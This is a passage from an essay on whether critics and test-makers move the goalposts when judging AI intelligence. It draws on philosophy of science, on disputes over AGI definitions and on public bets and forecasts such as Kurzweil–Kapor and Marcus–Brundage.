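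The charge of goalpost-moving is therefore weak against mathematicians who shared Thurston's view and stronger against institutions that ranked people by their theorems until AI could prove them. The declaration also doesn't downgrade any AI model. It states that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights", because solvers nearly always had to develop new ideas and then explain them to others. If a machine can produce a proof without anyone gaining the insight, a solution is no longer a reliable sign of it. The same reasoning applies to Raven's matrices, and it leaves open whether the machine itself understands anything.

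Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, draws a conclusion closer to Hofstadter's about chess. In the other reply that Proofs and Prompts published, he argues that if celebrated problems turn out not to be especially difficult for machines with enough computing power, that is itself a discovery. It would be a discovery about the problems, but Nguyen's argument is weaker than Hofstadter's because Deep Blue could only play chess. The models that solve these problems can also write software and hold a conversation, so there are plausible explanations other than the problems being easier than we thought.

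Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have come up with an idea. He admits that judging them is more subjective than checking a proof. Doğan doubts that AI will master proofs but remain incapable of other mathematical work, so AI may well write good motivated explanations too. If mathematicians then decided that these explanations had never mattered either, their position would be much harder to defend.

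### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake, called the ELIZA effect, of reading far more understanding into a program's words than the program has. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program asked whether her boyfriend had made her come there. Weizenbaum was alarmed to find that people confided in it and credited it with understanding, even when they knew how simple it was.

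Hofstadter, who popularised Tesler's line in 1979, also wrote about this error in the 1990s. His example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive observer might take for gratitude.

ELIZA's 23% win rate in Jones and Bergen's experiment may not be a good measure of the AI effect, since many judges chose ELIZA because it didn't match their idea of an AI system. One judge thought the program was sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. They were wrong about what modern AI is like, but they hadn't necessarily seen any intelligence in ELIZA's replies.

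The ELIZA effect makes it harder to recognise the AI effect. Someone who is impressed by ELIZA, reads its rules and then decides that it is just a computation is reacting as Brooks described, and is right. The rules show that the program has no knowledge to draw on, so we can predict that it will fail as soon as a user asks for a fact, and testers can check this.

Critics often give a similar explanation of language models, that they only predict the next word. That description fits GPT-2, which could barely write a consistent story, as well as models that solve research problems, so it can't be used to predict which tasks a given model will fail. Learning how a machine works justifies lowering its rating only when the explanation predicts particular failures and the machine then fails in those ways.

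## Telling criterion refinement from goalpost-moving

People are sometimes right to change a verdict after seeing a result. It is reasonable to think less of ELIZA after learning how it works, but not to think less of every machine that succeeds. Philosophers have long tried to say when people may change a theory or standard in response to awkward evidence, mostly without AI in mind. The ideas of Antony Flew, Imre Lakatos, Rudolf Carnap and Hasok Chang apply to AI tests with little adjustment.

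### Four accounts of changing a standard

Flew (1975), in *Thinking about Thinking*, imagines a Scot who reads about a sex maniac in Sidcup, England, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later he reads about something even worse in Aberdeen. One counterexample refutes a claim about all Scots, so Flew thinks the man should withdraw it, perhaps in favor of a claim about most Scots. Instead, the man says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing.

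The new sentence sounds like the old one, but no newspaper report could refute it, because the speaker will refuse to call any offender a true Scotsman. The same thing happens if someone says that no machine can write a good poem, reads a good poem by a machine, and replies that no machine can write a *truly* good one. The fault is in presenting the new claim as the old one. People may change their minds openly, as Hofstadter did when he said he used to think chess required thought and no longer did.

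In Flew's other well-known story, reprinted in *Antony Flew and his famous atheist article* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011), a believer insists that a gardener tends a clearing in the jungle. Nobody sees the gardener, so the believer says he is invisible. An electric fence and bloodhounds detect nothing, so the believer adds that he is intangible and scentless. A sceptic finally asks how this gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew wrote the story about belief in God, but in *Letters to the Editor* he denied having called such beliefs meaningless. He had wanted believers to say what event they would accept as a disproof.

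The philosopher of science Lakatos thought that scientists often do well to protect a theory from contrary evidence. The blogger gus1365199 illustrates this view in *Summits and Goalposts* with two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet should be, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Followers of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, also kept their theory, by adding extra circles to the planets' orbits. The circles fitted the known movements but led to no discovery. Lakatos called a line of research progressive if its revisions predict new facts, and degenerating if they only absorb old ones.

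Nobody can always tell criterion refinement from goalpost-moving at the time. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, by the same reasoning that had led them to Neptune. They never found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the discrepancy.

Aguilera Briones traces the idea of redesigning concepts to Carnap's "explication", the deliberate replacement of a defective everyday concept with a more precise one that suits some purpose. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one in most cases, exact, fruitful (helpful for stating general laws) and, if possible, simple. His example was "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because animals with gills and cold blood have much more in common with each other than the animals the old concept covered. Whales stopped counting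 as fish, although the animals themselves had not changed. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that someone who swaps a concept for a neater one may have changed the subject instead of answering the question.

The history of the thermometer is the closest parallel to the problem of AI tests. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers to his own standard, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of the same name. Makers later agreed on fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water. But as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, thermometers that agree at both points can disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol one reads 44°C and a water one reads 26°C. To tell which is right, we would need to know the true temperature, which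 we can't measure without a thermometer.

Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this problem in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. Mercury came closest, reading 38.6 degrees when the calculated temperature was 40. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, which John Dalton and others disputed. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury failed this test: when an air thermometer showed 350°C, two mercury thermometers made of different glass showed 354°C and 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees.

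Regnault's test needed no theory of heat, but it checked only for consistency. Water thermometers could agree perfectly with each other and all be wrong. Regnault had just shown that mercury thermometers were unreliable, but he still used one to correct for the air in the narrow tubes of his apparatus, where the error was too small to matter.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, inquiry starts from an imperfect position and uses its own results to correct it. People first trusted thermometers because their readings broadly agreed with touch, then used them to show that touch misleads, for instance when lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. The NYU notes call the starting rule the "principle of respect", since each new standard first affirms the existing one, even if it later overturns parts of it. People would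 never have trusted a thermometer that put ice above boiling water. In the same way, a new definition of intelligence has to agree with the old one about clear cases, such as an ordinary adult and a pocket calculator.

### Six checks and what can go wrong with them

These accounts, together with the definition of goalpost-moving, suggest six questions to ask about any changed criterion:

1. Did somebody name the flaw before anyone passed (or, if the change makes a criterion easier, before anyone failed)?
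2. Is there a reason for the change that doesn't depend on who passed or failed?
3. Does the new criterion treat people and older systems by the same rule?
4. Does it predict something that the old one missed?
5. Could any result satisfy it?
6. Who gains?

Asking about timing is problematic because flaws often become visible only when a system exploits them. *Summits and Goalposts* reports an example from a student who had close friends online and had never met them. Those friendships had always rested on the assumption that if one friend travelled near the other, they would meet. No one had needed to state this assumption, and the student noticed it only when AI companions appeared.

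Late discovery of a flaw is therefore weak evidence of goalpost-moving, while an early warning is fairly strong evidence of refinement. Suppose that half of all changes are refinements, and that somebody had named the flaw in advance for half of the refinements but only a tenth of the goalpost-moves. An early warning then raises the chance that a change is a refinement from 50% to 83%, while the lack of one lowers it only to 36%. Early warnings are weaker evidence when more critics are complaining about tests. If somebody had complained in advance in 40% of the goalpost-moves, a warning would raise the chance only to 56%.

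Another worry about requiring an independent reason is that clever people can find a reason for anything. But a reason can be good even if someone went looking for it, and we can test whether they believe it by checking that they also apply it when it counts against them. A company that discards test questions for wrongly rejecting its model's answers should be as willing to discard questions that wrongly accept them. The check also has to allow reasons based on *how* a system passed. Deep Blue's exhaustive search was a fair reason to treat chess as a weaker sign of intelligence, and we could learn about it only from a machine that played well.

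The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues against the demand for equal treatment in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A quick glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, he writes, but if we learned that many people were making convincing imitations, we would have to look harder, and doing so would not be prejudice. Likewise, he argues, we know that other people think with brains like ours, so their good answers are evidence of intelligence in a way that a computer's are not.

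He is right that the same answers can support different conclusions. But the shopper who hears about imitation apples can cut one open, and a real apple would pass that test. Equal treatment here means that people and machines face the same follow-up tests, and that anyone who doubts the machine can propose one. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) raises the harder question of whether people and machines should also get equal resources. A model draws on far more data, memory and energy than a person does, and the reader compares crediting it with human-level ability to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved birdlike flight. Whether resources matter depends on the construct being measured. They are part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, but an employer who wants a report translated may not care about them,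 except as a cost.

Judging revisions by their predictions has the Vulcan problem, since we learn only later which revisions were fruitful. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, complained that without a time limit no failing research programme could ever be written off, because it might still recover. Some good revisions, such as correcting a wrong answer in an answer key, also predict nothing new.

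Dhar and colleagues describe a habit of treating success on fixed tasks as progress towards intelligence but never as reaching it, much as the believer in the invisible gardener never accepts a result as decisive. But some honest criteria can't be met by a score alone. When another reader asked Maudlin whether outstanding performance could ever persuade him by itself, he said no, because a big enough look-up table could produce the same outputs. Unlike the believer, he could still change his mind if he had evidence about how the answers come about. The question should therefore be whether any evidence, rather than any score, could satisfy the criterion. Even a "yes" tells us little about whether the criterion is a good one, since the clause that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit could be satisfied but measured the wrong thing.

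Asking who gains is the easiest check to misuse. Aguilera Briones points out that a criterion isn't false because its author profits from a particular verdict, although the profit does compromise the author's independence, as when a firm writes its own safety standard. Nearly everybody has something at stake, since sceptics have reputations and subscribers, test makers need demand for new tests, and companies have products to sell. Whichever side gains, the gain is a reason to look harder at the criterion's other features.

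### Did critics raise the bar for AGI after models had met it?

The charge of goalpost-moving comes up most often over AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued in 2023 that ChatGPT and its rivals already had the most important parts of it. In February 2026 four academics from the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a similar case in a comment in *Nature*. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who co-wrote the Turing test study.) Put together, the two essays support this argument:

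1. The earlier standard for general intelligence was competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks, at about the level of an individual person.
2. Today's models have that competence.
3. Their behaviour is good enough evidence of it, as it is for people.
4. The further things that critics ask for, such as a body, goals of its own or near-perfect reliability, were not part of the earlier standard, or are things that people lack too.
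5. Therefore today's models have general intelligence, and people who deny it have raised the bar.

For the earlier standard, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig appeal to the everyday meanings of "general" and "intelligence". The models of 2023 could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task, work with images as well as text, use dozens of languages and follow instructions for tasks nobody had trained them on. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer although it was slow and unreliable. Chen and colleagues also avoid an exact threshold. They rely on clear cases, as Chang's principle of respect would suggest, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

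Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that others have since weakened the term. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition gives little support to either side, because it treats intelligence as a matter of degree and sets no threshold for AGI that a system could have met or a critic could have raised.

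Scientific American credits the earliest use of the term "AGI" to the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997. He defined it as systems that could be used in practically any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. Today's models don't meet that definition, so critics who say that AGI hasn't arrived are not asking for more than Gubrud did. But his definition was also about useful work, which weakens the critics' complaint that economic definitions are a recent departure. Turing's famous paper is another possible standard, but the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes on Daily Nous that Turing asks in it whether machines can think and, after the title, hardly mentions intelligence.

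The best-documented dispute over the definition of AGI is between Legg and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models. Marcus defined AGI in a blog post as any flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond)" that of people, and says that Legg and Ben Goertzel, who helped coin the term, approved. In 2023 Legg described AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people typically do. Marcus compared this to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. Legg had said that some people now set the bar so high that most humans would fail, and took this as a sign of progress.

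Marcus dates his definition to May 2023 in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, but his posts from 2023 place it a year or more earlier, when he was offering Elon Musk a bet on AGI. The earlier date is probably right. If so, he had asked for human-level reliability before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

But Marcus's argument against Legg demands more than his own definition, which asked only for reliability *comparable* to a human's. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, he writes, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, and an AGI should do what we ask of it as dependably as a calculator does. Someone who accepts the definition can still deny that the models of 2023 met it, because they invented facts and broke the rules of chess more than a competent person would. Both men's charges therefore have some merit.

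In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that models could competently do "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", as long as someone could pose it in words and measure the result. Marcus and Davis called this obviously false in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), listing as counterexamples tasks such as cross-examining a hostile witness and reading and understanding a whole book. They also argued that being useful in unplanned ways is not the same as being intelligent. Physicists shared papers on the World Wide Web before anyone sold shoes on it, they said, but that generality doesn't make it an AGI.

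Chen and colleagues could cite stronger models. According to Johnson's account for their university, they weigh evidence in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the kind a Turing test checks. The middle tier consists of gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. Few people reach the top tier, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, so it can't be a condition of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models have reached the lower two tiers.

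Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer that tests isolate narrow skills and that developers train models to do well on them. Part of their evidence is now out of date. They discounted AI's mathematical results as fast recombination of known techniques on problems that were sometimes merely obscure, but the Fields medallists who signed the September 2026 declaration accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. They also cite an economist's estimate that AI will add no more than 0.66% to productivity over ten years. Companies can be slow to use a capable system, so slow growth would be weak evidence that the system isn't capable. Chollet's objection, that skill gained from training data isn't intelligence, doesn't depend on evidence of this kind.

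The most direct evidence against the claim of human-level competence is that none of the six models Hong tested on Epoch's everyday work reached the standard expected of an employee. Chen and colleagues answer that no individual is good at everything, and in Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". A reader of Leiter Reports thinks this sets the bar low where it suits them. But a person who can't do number theory can usually learn a new job, and failing at one office's work is little evidence of whether a model can. To test the claim, we would need to know how much the models improve after some weeks on the job, as a new employee would.

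Maudlin's look-up table is also an objection to the premise that behaviour is enough. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had not seen before. Nobody concludes that the pigeons could reason about people in general. In a more recent study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back while the models still answered confidently. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that engineers build language models to produce the signs of thought, so using those signs as proof of thought is circular.

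Salvaggio's point is strong against the Turing test and weaker elsewhere. Students prepare for exams too, and an exam is still informative if the questions are new. A persuasive imitation of a mathematician would not produce correct proofs of open problems. The news study is a better objection, because it identifies a difference in behaviour that further tests can detect.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig separate two kinds of criticism. An empirical critic predicts that a method won't work, and a system that passes a well-made test proves the critic wrong. A prescriptive critic says that a system must pass the test and also be built in a certain way. They reply to the prescriptive critic that passing the test should be enough, "and if it is not, the test should be amended". That answers critics who insist on biological brains. But they also concede a good deal to the people they accuse of reluctance,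 who say they are amending tests that turned out to be insufficient.

**Whether the extra requirements are new.** Chen and colleagues argue that a body isn't necessary, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser, and an imaginary alien that we know only by radio. The philosopher Daniel Story replies on Daily Nous that they define the system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, so the alien doesn't qualify if controlling a body is a cognitive task. They could fairly limit the definition to non-physical tasks, as DeepMind's levels do, but that limit is their choice, and critics who include bodies aren't inventing a requirement. Marcus's tests for AGI included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which extends an older proposal by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak that a machine should be able to make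 coffee in a stranger's house.

Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks this assumes what it should prove, since a general intelligence might need to form new goals when circumstances change. Even if he is wrong, his requirement was not invented to exclude chatbots, because Legg and Hutter defined intelligence in terms of goals in 2007 and OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous" systems.

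Of the points the two sides dispute, reliability comes closest to one that evidence could settle. Chen and colleagues observe that people have false memories and biases and state them with confidence. A commenter on Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can usually say which parts of an answer are shaky, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. Testers can ask both how confident they are in their answers and count how often each is right.

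The argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion in general. People who used the Turing test as their standard and dropped it in 2025 did raise the bar after a machine had met it. Gubrud's definition, and Marcus's definition as he first wrote it, set a bar that the models of 2023 hadn't reached. Some people lowered the bar, and according to Marcus and Davis, Legg thought that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had done so. A friend of the Scientific American writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, which is probably true. But they would also have assumed from its conversation that it could do everything else a fluent speaker can, and some would have changed their minds after working with it for a month.

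*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) describes the same quarrel over individual tests. Optimists treat gains on a test as gains in intelligence and accuse critics of moving the goalposts, while sceptics treat one low score as proof that language models will never have the ability. The paper proposes measuring whether a model can do a particular job, which is what most people want to know anyway. This would settle many practical questions, but it would not answer whether a machine is intelligent.

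### The checks applied to six changes

The table applies the six checks to cases from ARC Prize, METR, OpenAI and the history of AI. The answers are judgments, and some could reasonably be different.

| Change | Flaw named first? | Independent reason? | Same rule for all? | New prediction? | Could evidence satisfy it? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 replaced by ARC-AGI-2 | yes | mostly | partly | partly | yes | ARC Prize |
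| Adapter score added to ARC-AGI-3 | no | yes | partly | yes | yes | developers, OpenAI first |
| METR's penalty removed, March 2026 | no | yes | yes | no | no pass mark | nobody obvious |
| OpenAI's persuasion category dropped, April 2025 | no sign of it | partly | yes | no | no | OpenAI |
| Chess no longer a sign of intelligence | not by Hofstadter | yes | partly | yes | depends on what replaced it | human pride |
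| Turing test no longer a test of intelligence | by some critics | yes | yes | yes | depends on what replaced it | human pride |

ARC-AGI-2 does best on timing, because Chollet listed weaknesses in the first test in 2019 and search programs had exposed the worst one by 2020. *Summits and Goalposts* considers the series progressive in Lakatos's sense, since each test states in advance what the next kind of success would look like. That is a little generous, because although the new test separated o3 from the average person far more than the old one had, ARC Prize wrote some of the puzzles around the failures of reasoning models, so part of that gap was built in. A correct prediction about something other than ARC scores would be stronger evidence that the series is progressive.

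ARC-AGI-2 corrected known flaws but left one in place. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, note that an ARC puzzle lets the solver test a rule on the demonstrations before answering, so a program can try huge numbers of rules and submit the one that fits. Most problems outside mathematics don't allow this, because somebody who picks the wrong treatment or business partner can't go back and try the next. Pfister and Jud's criticism is good, although they published it only after o3's high score.

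The adapter score shows why the timing check has to cover complaints made after a low score as well as those made after a pass. OpenAI complained about the harness before any model had passed ARC-AGI-3, but its own model had just scored 7.8%, and it stood to gain. Its reason was still sound, because human players remember their own thoughts. It could also be tested on models OpenAI didn't control. If lost memory was holding models back, those models should improve with an adapter too, and the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon nearly doubled. Somebody who looked only at timing and motive would have dismissed a correct complaint.

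METR's penalty is a similar case, but without the self-interest. METR found its own mistake after publishing the results, and correcting it lowered the ratings of the strongest models. The correction led to no new predictions, but it didn't need to, because METR had no good reason for the penalty in the first place.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion does worst. Its one clear "yes" is that it treats all models alike, but this deserves almost no weight because dropping every category would do the same. After the change, no result about persuasion could affect a model's rating, just as no observation could affect the belief in the gardener. OpenAI's reason fits only the lower levels of persuasion. None of this proves that OpenAI made the change because of a particular model. No model had reached the High level that would have blocked a release, and outsiders don't know what the company expected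 of its next models.

Chess is another case where the timing of a revision is a poor guide to its merit. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1950 that a good chess program would force us either to admit that machines can think or to narrow our idea of thinking. People largely chose to narrow it, and Hofstadter did so only after Deep Blue had won a game. According to Pfister and Jud, critics usually argued that trying out vast numbers of moves isn't intelligent, that the intelligence belonged to the programmers, and that such systems fail when somebody alters the task. The last objection is the most useful because anybody could check it, and Deep Blue indeed couldn't play draughts.

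The Turing test has the strongest record of early warnings. Searle, Block and others objected to it, and in 2019 Chollet added that such tests rely on unreliable judges who have no clear definition of intelligence. Even so, people still disagree about what the 2025 result means. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that some think language models passed and are therefore intelligent, some think they passed but are not intelligent, and some deny that they passed.

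A single entry for chess or the Turing test hides a difference between people. Someone who relied on the Turing test until GPT-4.5 passed may now hold the same view as Block for the same reasons. Their criterion is as good as his, so the charge of goalpost-moving can only be about the person's history. Under the definition of goalpost-moving, the charge doesn't apply to a late convert who was persuaded by Block's argument. It applies only to a convert who wanted a way to deny the result, although both converts would say the same things.

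The checks on timing and gain give evidence about motive, while the checks on reasons, equal treatment, prediction and satisfiability help show whether the new criterion is good. When the two groups conflict, the second should decide which criterion to use, because a criterion can be good even if it was proposed for a bad motive. Timing and gain matter more when the reasons are hard to judge, as with a company's risk levels, where outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

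The checks can also give different results for two versions of the same demand. Marcus's requirement of human-level reliability does well on nearly all of them. He stated it early, it applies to people, it pointed to a failing that benchmark scores missed, and a model could meet it. The stricter requirement, that an AGI be as dependable as a calculator, fails the check on equal treatment because no person would meet it. It may still be the right requirement for a product.

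The checks can't recover a standard that nobody recorded. Marcus and Legg can argue about whether the other has moved the goalposts because both published their criteria, and readers can compare the wording. Most people who now say that AI is or isn't intelligent never wrote down what would have convinced them in 2020, so nobody, including them, can establish whether their standard has changed.

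## Fixing the criterion before the result

Some people wrote down years in advance what would convince them, and a few bet money on it. Their bets and forecasts are a good test of how much fixing the criterion early settles.

### Kurzweil and Kapor on the Turing test

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Turing hadn't specified how long the judges should have or how skilled they should be, so *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives a full procedure.

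In each trial, three judges chat by text with one computer and three people. Each judge interviews each of the four for two hours, 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must match or beat that of at least two of the people. A committee of three, with one member for each side and a third from the middle ground, appoints the judges.

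Even rules this detailed don't specify how many of a session's three or more trials the computer must pass. A computer with a 60% chance of passing each of three trials would pass all three only 22% of the time, but at least one 94% of the time, so the committee's choice of threshold could decide the bet.

GPT-4.5's success in the experiment by Jones and Bergen doesn't count toward the bet, because their judges had five minutes instead of two hours. Marcus's *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* argues that fooling many people some of the time doesn't mean a model could fool a trained judge. The bet doesn't require trained judges, so whether to use them is also up to the committee. Kurzweil has at least applied the longer standard against his own interest. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was said to have passed a short Turing test in 2014, he found the chatbot lacking and posted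 a transcript.

The bet is still open in late 2026. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put it to users of the forecasting website Metaculus, who in October 2025 gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a separate Metaculus question about a long, informed and adversarial Turing test, the median date was May 2029 and the upper quartile October 2033, which implies a 50% to 75% chance before 2030. The tests sound similar, so some of the difference may come from the detailed rules of each question.

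Forecasters already disagree about how the bet should end. On the prediction-market page *AGI When?*, one argues that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms. Another recalls the suggestion that Kapor would violate the bet's spirit if he won because the AI was not "dumb enough" to seem human. The first argument is doubtful, since GPT-4.5 needed only a prompt to play a convincing teenager. The second is harder to answer, since Ben Bergen, one of the experimenters, says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

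Kurzweil and Kapor can change a rule if it is inconsistent, unfair or infeasible, or if it conflicts with Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence. Kurzweil could argue that failing a machine for knowing too much conflicts with that intent. But Kapor would have to agree, and he would be giving up a winning position. The committee can change the rules only if one of the two men is unavailable.

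### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
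4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

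Miles Brundage wins his bet with Gary Marcus if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. If AI could do all the tasks except those three, Brundage would lose. He would then pay $20,000 to charity, whereas Marcus would pay $2,000 if Brundage won, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Early in 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%.

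A panel of judges approved by both men will decide. The judges can count a task as done even if nobody has tried it, as long as they think it was feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This stops Brundage from losing because nobody tried a task that had no commercial value, but the judges may have to rule on what a system could have done.

Marcus and Brundage have also amended the terms in public. They specified that the biographies and obituaries should match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about task 10, they limited it to proofs that rely mainly on results already in computer-checked libraries, and set the pass mark at 20 out of 20 papers. They called this a softening, but a system that handled 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time. They still list the amount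 of extra reading that a proof may require as "TBA".

The Riemann hypothesis shows how hard the judges' job could be. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof discovered together with Claude. The hypothesis was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and a person helped find the proof. Judges could reject the proof based on the wording of task 9, or they could reasonably accept it as strong evidence of what the task was meant to detect.

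*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to develop a definition of AGI, under which GPT-5 scored 57%, and then shifting the debate to the bet's ten requirements, which it says look more like superintelligence. The bet is about ten months older than the definition, which counts against the accusation. But Forrester has a point about the difficulty, and a reader made the same complaint about tasks 7 to 9 under the original post. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so a system that failed could still be AGI. Anyone with two published standards can also choose which one to cite after seeing the result.

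Forrester wrote its AGI criteria in August 2025 and, without changing them, judged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met them. Forrester defined AGI as software that acts on its own across domains, but its first stage, "competent AGI", requires only effective work in one domain under close supervision. A system can therefore reach the first stage without meeting the general definition.

### Metaculus and a prize that no longer exists

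In January 2020 Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users to forecast when a single system would be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
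- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The condition about the Loebner Prize has caused the most trouble. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 contest, in which four judges each questioned a chatbot and a person for 25 minutes, and a chatbot needed to fool half the judges to win silver. Even a perfect imitator, with a 50% chance of being picked as the human by each judge, would have fooled at least two of the four only 69% of the time. No chatbot ever fooled half the judges. The organisers had dropped the judges by 2019 and ended the contest after that year.

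Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September 2021, two years after the last contest, and the site later resolved it as "Ambiguous". Anthony's question avoided this problem because it refers to the *type* of test that would win, but someone then has to decide what that type is. Metaculus's administrators noted that judges in past contests had asked chatbots Winograd schema questions, and concluded that the test must be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges. This is a sensible reading, but it is a new rule, and nobody regularly holds such a contest any more.

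Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* made that condition a separate question. In December 2024 the question was closed and awaiting resolution, with the community forecast at 60%.

According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick listed three of the four conditions as met in March 2026, leaving only the Atari game: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. But Anthony asked for a single system to meet all the conditions, and Mollick listed three different ones. GPT-4.5's five-minute test also doesn't match the administrators' reading of the Turing test condition. A recent model could satisfy the purpose of the SAT condition and still break its terms. It can surely do the mathematics, but companies train on so much internet text that they could hardly promise that the text included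 fewer than ten SAT exams.

The forecasts reflect these problems. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the expected date was 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, then January 2026. The Metaculus estimate has since moved later, to October 2027 as of October 2025 and June 2028 as of June 2026. Models improved greatly in those eight months, but the expected date stayed two years away. Forecasters were probably predicting when someone would run the tests as much as when a model could pass them.

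In late November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) was still linking the question to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and to a model's identification of the artist behind an anonymous 1808 sketchbook. Neither has much to do with the question's terms, which include an Atari game and a Turing test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that forecasting sites are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The history of this question suggests instead that its criteria became outdated.

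### Ajeya Cotra marks her own forecasts

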